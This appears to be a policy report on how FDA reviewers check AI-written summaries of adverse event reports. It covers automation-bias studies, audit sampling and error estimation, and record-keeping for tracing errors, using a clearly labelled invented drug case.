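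*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan that tested how doctors respond to flawed output from a language model. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

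Three physicians who didn't know which version each participant had received then scored the diagnoses and the reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 85 percent and the group with flawed advice 73 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the difference on those cases was probably about 28 points, if the two groups did equally well on the rest. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of those assigned flawed advice never saw it.

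The trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the difference may come from the good advice that the second group missed, and not from harm done by the bad advice. To separate the two, researchers can record people's judgments before and after they see the AI's answer, and count how often a correct judgment turns into a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites this as a more precise measure of automation bias.

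Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly and very experienced radiologists 82 percent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20 and 46 percent.

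Checking a summary mostly means comparing two texts, whereas diagnosing a patient or reading a mammogram requires judgment. In the experiment closest to this task, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, along with a figure for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. Participants had to decide whether the figure was right, and many accepted wrong figures even though the answer was in the table. They did so more often if they had to correct any error they flagged. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitudes toward AI mattered most, and people who were skeptical of it found errors more reliably than people who liked it.

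*For the record* reports that, in research on notes drafted by speech-recognition software, human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But the clinician who corrects a medical note has usually met the patient and can remember what happened, while an FDA reviewer knows only what the report contains. The paper also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to recognize that something is absent.

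Doctors may also be less easily influenced by AI in everyday work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. Software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a mistake, since a doctor who agreed with a mostly correct chatbot would write much the same notes as one who ignored it.

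The experiments may exaggerate the danger because their suggestions were wrong far more often than a current model's summaries would probably be. The suggestions were wrong for about a quarter of the mammograms and, in the group given flawed advice, for half of the written cases. But rare errors can be harder to catch. If 3 percent of summaries contain an important error, a reviewer who checks perfectly still has a 40 percent chance of finding none in the first 30. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on a system, and made more mistakes, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. A reviewer whose first month with a tool goes well may therefore check less carefully afterward.

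### Why reviewers accepted one tool and resisted another

FDA staff have been selective about the software they accept. Ball and colleagues describe how safety reviewers accepted an earlier tool that looked for duplicate reports but resisted another that estimated whether a drug had caused the event, although the developers had involved them in the design of both.

During a six-month trial, reviewers could run the duplicate finder on their own case series. It used many of the clinical details they compared by hand, and it showed which details two reports shared. Reviewers could put the reports side by side and quickly decide whether the software was right, without having to trust it. Some said it had found duplicates they would have missed, and one wrote that the tool "doesn’t replace my deduplication process but is a helpful addition".

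The causality software's ratings were harder to check. The software used some features of the reports that reviewers did not, and it did not use outside knowledge, such as the effects of a patient's other medicines. The developers suggested that reviewers could start with the cases it rated as most likely to be drug-related, but reviewers saw little benefit because they would still have had to assess every case in the series. They also had no agreed answer to compare with a rating, because the three experts in the underlying study had all agreed on only 61 percent of reports. Reviewers worried that even a simpler version, which only sorted out reports with too little information to assess, might discard an important one. They asked to see and understand the algorithm's components instead of relying on its final classification.

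Whether reviewers accepted a tool depended on how easily they could check its output. They could benefit from the duplicate finder without having to trust it, because keeping its correct suggestions and rejecting the wrong ones took little effort. With the causality software, they had to either trust the rating or redo the whole assessment.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer more to an AI the harder its output is to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI is easier than doing the task alone. This may be why explanations made matters worse in the trivia experiment, where participants could not quickly test them without following a link.

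If a summary wrongly says that a patient was admitted to hospital, a reviewer can disprove it by finding the sentence in the narrative about the emergency room. To find an omission, the reviewer has to read the whole narrative and then decide whether the missing fact matters, which is part of the causality assessment. In a small pilot study of a single case series, Wu and colleagues found that a language model rated some ambiguous cases as clear enough for a causality assessment when human reviewers thought they were not. A summary that overstates certainty in the same way may make an ambiguous case look clear to the reviewer who has to check it.

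The reviewers' resistance is encouraging, because skeptical people caught more errors in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. But the causality software produced a rating, which experts readily question. Reviewers may be less suspicious of a summary, because it looks like something a colleague might have written.

### Overruling the tool

In principle, FDA staff can overrule Elsa. Its disclaimer reserved regulatory decisions for human experts, and the agency has announced nothing that would require a reviewer to accept a summary.

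A reviewer can accept a summary in a second, but rejecting it may mean rewriting it and correcting a document that already quotes it. *Bias in the Loop* found that this kind of extra work made participants more likely to let errors pass. Managers could also discourage corrections by judging reviewers on how many reports they complete.

Reviewers may be more careful when they are accountable for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this some support, noting that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. But accountability doesn't give reviewers more time. A reviewer who has to approve 500 summaries a day would take the blame for errors they had no real chance of finding, while the agency could cite those approvals as proof of oversight.

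### How many errors survive

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries and 30 contain an important error. Reviewers open the source in 40 percent of cases, and when they do, they catch 80 percent of the errors. They therefore open 12 of the 30 faulty cases and catch about 10 errors. The other 20 survive. In general:

errors that survive = errors × (1 − share of sources opened × share of errors caught)

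Suppose also that a reviewer takes 12 minutes to read a report and summarize it by hand, or 200 hours for all 1,000 reports. Reading a machine-written summary takes 2 minutes, and comparing it with the report takes another 8.

| Sources opened | Errors caught in opened cases | Errors that survive, out of 30 | Reviewers' time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 20 | 87 hours | 113 hours |
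| 40% | 100% | 18 | 87 hours | 113 hours |
| 100% | 50% | 15 | 167 hours | 33 hours |
| 100% | 80% | 6 | 167 hours | 33 hours |

Reviewers would catch only two more errors if they paid perfect attention to the reports they already open. Opening every report would let them catch about 14 more, but would take 80 of the 113 hours saved. If the comparison took 10 minutes instead of 8, no time would be saved. The table also leaves out the time needed to correct errors.

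The calculation assumes that reviewers don't know where the errors are when they choose which sources to open. If a software check guided their choice, so that the 400 reports they opened included 70 percent of the faulty ones, about 13 errors would survive instead of 20, with no extra reading. The word probabilities in the FDA's 2024 test would not have helped with this, but a program that compares drug names, dates and outcomes might.

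Reviewers have time to read full reports late in the review. At 8 minutes per report, reading the 20 reports in the calvoprine series would add 2 hours and 40 minutes to an evaluation that can last a year. Reading the two million reports that FAERS received in 2025 at the same rate would occupy about 150 people full time.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One way to reduce over-reliance on AI is to have people decide before they see its answer, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that work. A safety reviewer could read the narrative and note the time to onset and the result of any restart of the drug before opening the summary. This should protect well against omissions, because the reviewer already knows what the summary should contain. Reading the narrative first also removes most of the time saved, so it makes more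 sense for a case series than for weekly screening.

Software could instead block approval until the reviewer has opened the report, though reviewers might then open it and barely look. In the example above, reviewers open 40 percent of reports and catch 80 percent of the errors in those, or 32 percent overall. Requiring them to open every report would therefore help as long as they caught more than 32 percent of the errors.

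Warnings can help as well. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numeric accuracy rating and a traffic-light color. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without warnings, though the plausible range, from 1.4 to 13.9 points, includes very small benefits.

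Because the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, the trial can't show which helped. The deliberate errors may also have been easier for the three models to detect than real silent errors would be. A green light on a faulty summary could make a reviewer less careful than no light would.

Training alone is not enough, as the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still did worse with flawed advice. All the participants had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. The content of the training may matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later, and suggests helping them form accurate expectations. The FDA could have new users of Elsa check a set of summaries with known errors, including an omitted drug restart and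 a false hospital admission, and then show them what they missed. The results would also give the agency its own figure for the share of errors that reviewers catch.

### Losing the skill to judge a report

Athni worries that reviewers who rely on AI to synthesize evidence may slowly lose the ability to evaluate it themselves. This is plausible, but no one has measured it among FDA reviewers. Recent work cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that people who received fluent assistance felt strongly that they understood the material but learned the least. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which people who had worked with AI were less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone.

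New staff may be more likely than experienced reviewers to miss errors in a summary. Someone who has read thousands of narratives knows that a good one usually reports what happened after the patient stopped the drug, and may notice when a summary leaves this out. Someone who learned the job from summaries might not expect to see it. The mammogram experiment suggests that such experience helps a lot when the AI is wrong, and the FDA is trying to replace people who had it. The agency's spokesperson told BioSpace that former employees were seeking to return, which would restore some of that experience.

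This loss can be avoided. Many reports are duplicates or contain too little detail for a reviewer to learn much from them, so skipping them does little harm. At the 12 minutes per report assumed above, a reviewer who read ten well-chosen reports a week without a summary would spend only about two hours on them. However, an understaffed office tends to drop this kind of practice first.

### Compared with reports that nobody reads

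The FDA does not have enough experts to read every report carefully, which seems much better than having people review AI summaries. Wu and colleagues write that relying on manual review alone is becoming harder, and that manual review also has delays and errors. For many reports, people may now look at little more than the coded fields and the statistical counts that include them.

Suppose a team has 40 hours for 1,000 liver reports, and 10 of them describe a positive rechallenge. At 12 minutes each, the team can read 200 full reports. If it picks them at random, it will find two of the rechallenges on average. If it instead reads machine-written summaries of all 1,000, it will need about 33 hours and have time left to check 50 full reports. Even if the summaries omit two of the rechallenges, the team will see the other eight and can confirm each one in the original report.

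The real difference would be smaller, because reviewers don't pick reports at random. They can use the coded fields to find serious cases, and those fields sometimes record what happened when a patient restarted the drug. The team that reads by hand also knows it has 800 reports left, while the team with the summaries may believe it has covered everything and has no reason to look for the two cases it missed.

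The advantage of a summary depends on what it replaces. During the first screening of a large group of reports, often no one would otherwise read the full report, so even an imperfect summary can bring a case to a reviewer's attention. In the causality assessment, a summary would replace a full reading by an expert, who would probably have found any rechallenge the summary omitted.

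## Auditing the summaries and correcting what has spread

When reviewers approve summaries one at a time, nobody learns how many errors they miss. To find out, the FDA would need people who did not approve the summaries to compare a sample with the original reports. If they found a serious error, the agency would have to trace it through every document and decision that relied on the summary.

### Four kinds of checking

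People look for errors in AI summaries for four different purposes:

| Activity | Who does it, and when | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one summary | The approver, before anyone relies on it | Does this summary match this report? |
| Validating a tool | Testers, before staff start to use it | Is the tool good enough for this task? |
| Auditing a tool in use | People who did not approve the summaries, at regular intervals | How often do approved summaries contain errors? |
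| Investigating an incident | A team, after someone finds a serious error | What caused it, and what else did it affect? |

A good result in one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good result in another. Wu and colleagues point out that a model can reach acceptable accuracy on a benchmark and still need two more kinds of validation. Drug-safety experts have to confirm that its output preserves the medically relevant details, and someone has to test how reviewers use that output in their daily work. A tool that passed every test before launch could still lead to errors if reviewers later stopped opening the reports. An audit would detect this problem because it measures the tool and its users together.

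### Audits that already exist

Audits are routine in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*, EU legislation in force since July 2012 requires both companies and regulators to audit their pharmacovigilance systems. The Romanian medicines agency's adaptation, *Pharmacovigilance audits* (2013), covers auditors' independence, planning according to risk and follow-up of recommendations. The European Commission's *Quality systems framework for GMP inspectorates* includes internal audits, change control and corrective action for the agencies that inspect drug factories. None of these documents binds the FDA, but they could serve as models.

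Companies have long experience with such audits. *Using Statistical Modeling for Enhanced and Flexible Pharmacovigilance Audit Risk Assessment* analyses 1,171 findings from audits of the drug company Roche's local affiliates between 2011 and 2019. Roche carried out about 24 audits a year, typically with around six findings each. To judge where the risk was highest, the researchers looked at how many errors in case reports one quality review had missed and a later one had caught. The FDA could use the same measure for AI summaries by counting the errors that auditors find after a reviewer has approved a summary.

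These audits cover whole systems, so passing one doesn't show how accurate individual summaries are. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by experts from regulators, companies and universities for the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), gives more specific advice. It recommends setting performance targets in advance, having experts examine samples of the output, and returning to fuller human review if performance drops.

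Companies don't necessarily work this way yet. In one of the report's examples, a company uses GPT models to search and summarize hundreds of thousands of safety documents. Its staff checked the results by hand, but "no formal metrics were collected". CIOMS notes that the company built the tool before the guidance came out, and the company expects to collect users' quality assessments systematically.

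The FDA's announcements describe no audit of its AI summaries, so such an audit is still a proposal. But most of the steps it would need have precedents in drug safety or medical research.

### Defining a consequential error

Auditors need a written definition of a consequential error before they start, or one may count a missing brand name while another ignores it. For adverse event reports, the definition could cover any error that might change a reviewer's conclusion about whether the report meets the case definition, whether the event is serious or how likely the drug is to have caused it. Omitting a positive rechallenge would count as consequential, but omitting the patient's ethnicity usually would not. CIOMS recommends an explicit guideline for people who make such judgments, and including borderline examples in it would help.

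The definition also has to specify what the error rate is a percentage of. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* describes a check of the most important data on all 486 patients in a clinical trial. It found 36 errors in 7,686 data points, or 0.47 percent. But 30 of the errors concerned reports of serious adverse events. There were only 571 of these events, so there was about one error for every 19. A safety reviewer relies on a summary as a whole, so the most useful figure is the share of summaries with at least one consequential error.

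### Drawing the sample

The same trial team checked less important data for only 25 of the 486 patients. This follows the common quality management principle of adapting the quality system to how important each task is (ANM, 2013).

It would make sense to check a larger share of the AI summaries that involve deaths, children, new drugs or long narratives. An error about a death can have especially serious consequences. Reports about children are harder to replace if a drug is used mainly by adults, and a new drug may have unknown risks. A long narrative gives the model more to leave out. Within each group, software should pick the summaries at random, because people might choose tidy or memorable ones.

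The sample should also include reports that a reviewer set aside after reading the summary. If a model omits the sentence that makes a case important, the report may never reach a case series, and an audit limited to case series would miss the error.

Suppose FDA staff use 10,000 summaries in three months and 1,000 of them belong to the high-risk groups. Auditors check 300 of these and 300 of the others:

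| Group | Summaries | Checked | With a consequential error | Rate | Estimated faulty summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 1,000 | 300 | 12 | 4% | 40 |
| Other | 9,000 | 300 | 3 | 1% | 90 |

An estimated 130 of the 10,000 summaries, or 1.3 percent, are faulty. Dividing the 15 errors found by the 600 summaries checked would give 2.5 percent, almost twice as high, because high-risk summaries make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the total. CIOMS warns of a similar problem with test sets to which developers have added extra examples of a rare event. The table also shows that ordinary reports have a lower error rate but contain more than two thirds of the estimated errors, so auditors can't ignore them.

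### Two readers who work separately

Two people should compare each sampled summary with its report without seeing each other's verdict or knowing what the original reviewer decided. If they know that an experienced colleague approved the summary, they may check it less carefully. CIOMS recommends using several assessors where their judgments may be inconsistent, and preferably not telling them which AI model they are judging.

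To catch omissions, each auditor should read the report and list the facts that matter before opening the summary. If the report arrived on paper, the auditor should use the scanned page, not the digitized text. At the 10 minutes per summary assumed earlier, 600 summaries would take each auditor 100 hours.

When two auditors disagree, a third expert settles the disagreement. They should judge whether the summary matches the report, not whether the drug caused the event, since experts often disagree about causation. The auditors should also keep their original verdicts, because frequent disagreement probably means that the definition of a consequential error is too vague.

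It's also worth auditing both the model's first draft and the version the reviewer approved. If 4 percent of drafts contain a consequential error and 3 percent of approved versions do, reviewers are correcting only about a quarter of the faulty summaries.

### What a sample can show

If an audit of 300 randomly chosen summaries finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent, or 100 faulty summaries in every 10,000. With a true error rate of p, the chance that all 300 are correct is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. Statisticians call this estimate the rule of three because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked.

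The same formula gives the chance that an audit will find anything. If 0.5 percent of summaries are faulty, the probability that a random sample of 300 contains at least one faulty summary is 1 − 0.995^300, or 78 percent. To raise the probability to 95 percent, the auditors would need 598 summaries. Even then, they might find only one or two faulty summaries, enough to prove that errors occur but too few to estimate well how common they are.

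The FDA should therefore publish a range with every error rate. In the example above, 12 errors in 300 high-risk summaries are compatible with a true rate between about 2 and 7 percent, and 3 errors in 300 other summaries are compatible with a rate between about 0.2 and 2.9 percent. Readers would also need to know what counted as an error, what period the rate covers and which version of the tool was used.

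These ranges assume that the auditors noticed every error in the sample, which is unlikely. Comparing the two auditors' results gives an idea of how many they missed. Suppose that over a year one auditor finds 20 genuine errors and the other finds 15, and that 10 of these are the same. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's 20 errors. If that auditor finds half of all errors, the 15 they found imply a total of 30:

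estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors, so they probably missed about 5. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

The method works only if an error that one auditor misses is no harder than average for the other to find. But silent errors are plausible by definition, so both auditors may overlook the same ones. If the summaries contained another 20 errors that neither auditor could have noticed, the true total would be 50, but the estimate would still be 30. The estimate can also be too high if one auditor concentrates on omissions and the other on fabrications, because they would have few findings in common even if together they missed very little.

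### Deciding what rate is too high

An audit is more useful if the FDA decides in advance what results would make it act. *The national maternal near miss surveillance in China* describes a system that records deaths and serious complications among pregnant women. If checks show that a hospital has missed more than 1 percent of deaths or more than 5 percent of complications, the hospital has to re-examine all its data. The FDA could similarly set a stricter limit on errors in summaries of fatal cases than in other summaries.

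It may be too early to choose good limits, however. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* reports that clinics in a US research network asked for a fixed standard when audits of their data began. The researchers refused at first because they had no evidence to base one on. Instead, they compared the clinics with each other and investigated any whose error rate fell outside the plausible range for the whole trial. The FDA could likewise start by comparing groups of products or types of report.

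Correcting the errors in a sample leaves those in the other summaries untouched. *A Framework for Global Collaborative Data Management for Malaria Research* recommends correcting each random sample and drawing another until the error rate is acceptable. With 10,000 summaries and an error rate of 1 percent, each sample of 300 would remove about 3 of the 100 errors. The framework also recommends using past errors to improve prevention, which is likely to help much more with AI summaries because a better prompt can reduce errors in every future summary.

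### Planting errors to test reviewers

An audit measures how many errors remain, but it can't always show how carefully reviewers check. The FDA could measure that directly by planting errors in some of the summaries reviewers receive and counting how many they catch.

Suppose the agency plants 40 errors and reviewers catch 28, or 70 percent. If they caught 21 genuine errors in the same period, there were probably about 21 / 0.7 = 30 in total, and about 9 got through. With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 83 percent, so between 4 and 18 genuine errors may have got through.

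The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Reviewers would easily notice an age of 580, so a test with errors like that would make them appear more careful than they are. Testers could instead take errors that auditors have found before, such as a missing second drug, and reproduce them in other summaries.

CIOMS suggests using simulated errors in training to combat complacency, but people who know they are being tested will probably pay more attention than usual. Planting errors in everyday work would give a more realistic result, but it could put false information into a safety file. The software would have to reveal the error and restore the correct summary as soon as the reviewer made a decision. The agency should tell reviewers that they will be tested, though not when, and should not use the results to punish individuals. Otherwise, it may encourage them to reject anything that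 looks unusual.

Planted errors can also change the behavior they are meant to measure. CIOMS notes that people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones. If planting errors raises the share of faulty summaries from 1 percent to 5 percent, reviewers may become more alert. This is good for safety, but the 70 percent would no longer apply once the tests stopped.

### Why every change requires a new audit

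An error rate applies only to the version of a tool it was measured on, so any figure for Elsa from before its change of model would now be out of date. CIOMS says changes to an AI system should get the same scrutiny as its first use, and that people should concentrate their checks on what has changed.

An ordinary audit takes a long time to detect that a new version is worse. Suppose the old version makes a consequential error in 1 percent of summaries and the new one in 2 percent. Auditors would need to check about 2,300 randomly chosen summaries from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Staff might use the new version for months before the auditors finished.

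Testing on a fixed set of reports gives faster results. CIOMS mentions checking known pairs of inputs and outputs each time a system changes. For each test report, the FDA would store a list of facts the summary must include and mistakes it must avoid. The set could contain 200 difficult reports, including some with two suspected drugs, a negated diagnosis or a drug restart mentioned near the end. Testers should run each report several times because the output can vary. The results could reveal within a day that a new version often leaves out restarts, but they would not show the error rate in everyday use, since ordinary reports are easier.

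The agency could also decide beforehand how it will handle changes to Elsa. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts have described a "Predetermined Change Control Plan" for medical devices that use machine learning, in which the developer sets out the planned changes, how they will be tested and their likely benefits and risks. CIOMS suggests that the same principles might work in pharmacovigilance. For a new version of Elsa, such a plan could specify how many summaries people will check and what result would stop the switch.

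Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, warn that users may not know when a supplier updates a model. The FDA could run its test set every month, even if it believes nothing has changed.

### Monitoring by capability

Kellogg and colleagues propose a broader change in how health organizations monitor language models. Hospitals usually monitor each AI tool separately. This makes sense for a program trained to do one thing, such as predict sepsis from the records of a particular group of patients. Its accuracy will decline as the patients become less like those in its training data, so the hospital knows what to look for.

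Kellogg and colleagues argue that a language model can't be assumed to decline in the same way, because it was not trained for one task or one group of patients. Its performance varies for other reasons, such as changes in prompts, outdated knowledge and the way people use it. An organization may also use one model for dozens of tasks that depend on the same ability. Kellogg and colleagues therefore propose monitoring abilities such as summarization, translation and information extraction across all the tasks that use them.

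In their example, a hospital uses a model to summarize hospital stays, write consultation notes and prepare discharge instructions. Staff report missing information only occasionally in each task, and no pattern is visible. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It can then fix all three tasks by shortening the input.

The FDA might find a similar pattern by combining audits of adverse event summaries with audits of summaries of trial reports and inspection records. Suppose auditors check 300 summaries of each type and find 2, 3 and 2 omissions. Each type has too few omissions to show a pattern on its own. But if 6 of the 7 omissions are in summaries of the 90 longest documents, the rate for those is almost 7 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent for the other 810.

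To keep the work manageable, Kellogg and colleagues recommend checking many outputs automatically, including with a second model, and having people review the ones that are flagged. They add that people must regularly audit the second model too. To catch silent errors, these audits should include a random sample of the summaries it did not flag, because reviewers would otherwise never see the errors it missed.

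The proposal has not been tested, and the hospital is imaginary. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that their list of abilities is incomplete and that nobody has settled how often to check or what error rate should trigger action. Organizations know little about how the models they buy work, and a solution for one task may not work for another. Employees can also create their own prompts without reporting them. This could be a problem with Elsa 4.0, which lets staff set up custom agents, because auditors can't sample summaries they don't know about.

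Combining tasks can also hide a problem. If 5 percent of 200 adverse event summaries are faulty, but only 0.5 percent of 1,800 summaries of other documents are, the combined rate is just under 1 percent, which looks reassuring. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very risky uses will still need their own monitoring. A summary that replaces the full report in a causality assessment is arguably one of those uses, so capability-based monitoring would usefully supplement the audit of adverse event summaries but not replace it.

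### How one omission could reach a drug label

An invented case shows how far a single error can spread. A 44-year-old man took calvoprine for seven months without problems. He then started isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug well known to damage the liver, and became jaundiced five weeks later. The narrative mentions isoniazid once, in a sentence about his medical history, and the coded fields don't list it. The model leaves isoniazid out of the summary.

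The reviewer approves the summary without opening the report. Because the summary mentions no other drug, calvoprine seems the probable cause, and the man becomes one of the 20 patients in the case series. His injury appears to have begun eight months after the first tablet, while the other 19 patients' injuries began within three months.

The signal evaluation in the review document therefore states that the injury can occur "up to eight months after the start of treatment". The Safety Lead repeats this in the memorandum. The draft label advises doctors to test patients' liver enzymes every month for a year, although three months would have covered the other cases. If nobody notices, each patient will have nine unnecessary blood tests, and some may stop a useful medicine because of a harmless result.

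An auditor then finds the omission, because summaries about new drugs are more likely to be sampled. Investigators check whether the mistake was isolated and discover that someone had changed the prompt to ask for "drugs suspected by the reporter", and the model had begun to leave out all other drugs. The FDA should immediately withdraw this prompt and have reviewers read the full reports until it has a replacement.

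*Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* describes a precedent for the look-back, the search for earlier summaries and decisions that the same error may have affected. When auditors in a clinical research network decided that an error was systematic, they used its cause to find and correct similar errors throughout the database.

Suppose the log shows that staff used the faulty prompt for 1,400 summaries. A program compares the drug names in each summary with those in the report and flags 90. People read these 90 reports and confirm 35 consequential omissions. They also check 300 of the 1,310 summaries that the program did not flag, in case it missed misspelled names. They find no further omissions, but by the rule of three, up to 1 percent of the 1,310, or about 13 summaries, could still be faulty.

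The investigators also have to check reports outside the calvoprine series. In some of these, another medicine may have been the main suspect and the model may have left out calvoprine. Those patients would be missing from the series, so the same prompt could have made calvoprine look safer as well as more dangerous.

### The records a look-back needs

The investigation depends on records that the FDA would have to save when a reviewer uses a summary:

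| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Version of the source report | What information the model received |
| Model version and settings | Which other summaries came from the same version |
| Prompt, with any passages the software retrieved | Whether the instructions or the search caused the error |
| Original output and later edits | Whether the model or a person introduced the error |
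| Approver and time of approval | Whom to ask, and which decisions came afterward |
| Documents that used the summary | Where the error may have spread |

The last record is easy to forget, but without it investigators could identify all 35 faulty summaries and still have to search through review documents and memoranda for those that relied on them.

Wu and colleagues recommend also recording each step in which a model uses another program, such as a search tool or a drug dictionary. Such records need checking. When Llama-4, a language model from Meta, marked safety-related terms in adverse event reports for their pilot study, it sometimes invented the numbers marking where a term started and ended. A log that stored only these numbers could send an investigator to the wrong sentence. It would be safer to store the quoted passage as well and have software confirm that it appears in the report.

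CIOMS advises organizations to track versions of the AI system separately from versions of the surrounding software. If a log recorded only "Elsa 4.0", investigators could not tell whether the model or prompt had changed between two summaries. Kellogg and colleagues suggest keeping a shared database of errors and solutions, so a team that finds a fault in one task can warn people who use the model for other tasks.

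### Who needs to know, and when to reopen a decision

The reviewer who approved the summary should hear about the error first, since they may remember other cases like it. The Safety Lead and the rest of the evaluation team need to know before they do any more work on the label. If the Signatory Authority has already signed, they need a corrected memorandum that explains what changed. The people who maintain the tool must hear about the prompt, as must other staff who used it. If the manufacturer has received the draft label, it needs the correction too. The FDA should inform the public if it has already published advice based on the error.

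Before reopening a decision, the agency could ask whether the corrected facts would change its conclusion about the risk, the action it took or the advice it gave to doctors and patients. If any of these would change, it should reopen the decision. Otherwise, it can correct the file and record why the decision stands.

In the example, three of the 35 faulty summaries belong to the calvoprine series. Two of these cases, including the man who took isoniazid, no longer qualify, and the third changes from "probable" to "possible". The series shrinks from 20 cases to 18, and the reporting ratio falls from 5 to 4.5 per 100,000 prescriptions. The evidence that calvoprine can injure the liver remains strong, partly because of the woman whose injury returned when she restarted it. The FDA would keep the warning but reconsider its advice on testing, because the only case that began after three months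 turned out to have another likely cause.

Staff may never look at a closed file again, so the look-back should include any file they closed after relying on faulty summaries, even if the search takes longer.

### When a follow-up report changes the facts

A summary that was correct when written can also become misleading. Suppose a hospital reports that a patient taking calvoprine has severe liver failure, and the model summarizes this correctly. Three weeks later, the hospital reports in a follow-up that the patient has died and that an autopsy found a viral infection. The old summary now gives the wrong outcome and leaves out a strong alternative explanation for the liver failure.

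Software could prevent much of this by linking each summary to a particular version of the report and marking it as outdated when a new version arrives. It should also notify anyone who has used the summary in a case series or memorandum, because a new summary would not correct any old text already copied into those documents.

Auditors need to treat outdated summaries separately from inaccurate ones. If they compared the first summary with the latest version of the report, they would blame the model for omitting, for example, an autopsy that had not yet taken place. They should compare the summary with the version the model received, then check whether a newer version was available when the reviewer made the decision. If it was, the update did not reach the reviewer, and changing the model or the prompt would not fix that.

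## Rules and accountability when a summary feeds a decision

Suppose nobody had caught the isoniazid error, and calvoprine's label had told doctors to test every patient's liver for a year. The manufacturer or a patient might later ask who made that decision, who was responsible for the mistake and whether AI was involved. The FDA could easily name the official who signed the decision. It has published much less about who is responsible for an error in a summary, and people outside the agency may have no way to learn that AI wrote a summary.

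### What "assistive" leaves open

In November 2026 the FDA said its staff use AI in an "assistive capacity" for reviews, inspections and investigations, according to National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026). The agency's food program plans to use AI to detect signals in adverse event reports, among other tasks. The FDA promises that the AI output will inform its scientists' analysis and not replace it.

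Congress gave the power to require a label change to the health secretary, who delegates it to FDA officials, and a program can't legally hold it. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official for AI policy who now works at the research company Parexel, told PharmaVoice that she doesn't believe staff use Elsa for final decisions.

But "assistive" doesn't specify what a reviewer must do before relying on a summary. One reviewer may read the calvoprine narrative in full and keep the summary as a reminder, while another may read only the summary. The FDA could call both uses assistive, although only the first reviewer could notice that the summary had left out the restart.

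The FDA's broad public statements about its use of AI have proved incomplete before. Officials had said that the agency was not using AI for enforcement or external communications, but at the May 2026 conference officials acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about drug promotion, according to the law firm Skadden. The firm advises companies that receive such letters to look for signs that AI analysis contributed to the FDA's conclusions without human review.

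Staff also choose whether to use the tools. When it introduced agentic AI in December 2025, the FDA called the tool "entirely optional" and said more than 70 percent of staff were using Elsa voluntarily. Two reviewers in the same office may therefore prepare their case series differently, and the official who reads both can't tell which one relied on AI unless the reviewers say so.

### Who is responsible for the tools

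The FDA has two agency-wide AI councils. One deals with the agency's own use of AI and the other with policy on AI in the products it regulates, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Announces AI Councils Amid Calls for Greater Agency Transparency* (2025). The drug center also has a council, which the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* calls a "decisional body" for both internal and external matters. Any council that oversees internal use could reasonably set an acceptable error rate for summaries or order staff to withdraw a faulty prompt. The public descriptions give only broad areas of work, so it's unclear which council, if any, is responsible for these decisions.

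Makary resigned as commissioner in May 2026, and Jeremy Walsh, the chief AI officer, and Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer, have also left. After these departures, Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that it was unclear who was leading the FDA-wide work. She said officials at recent conferences had spoken only for their own divisions, which might mean that each division is going back to its own approach.

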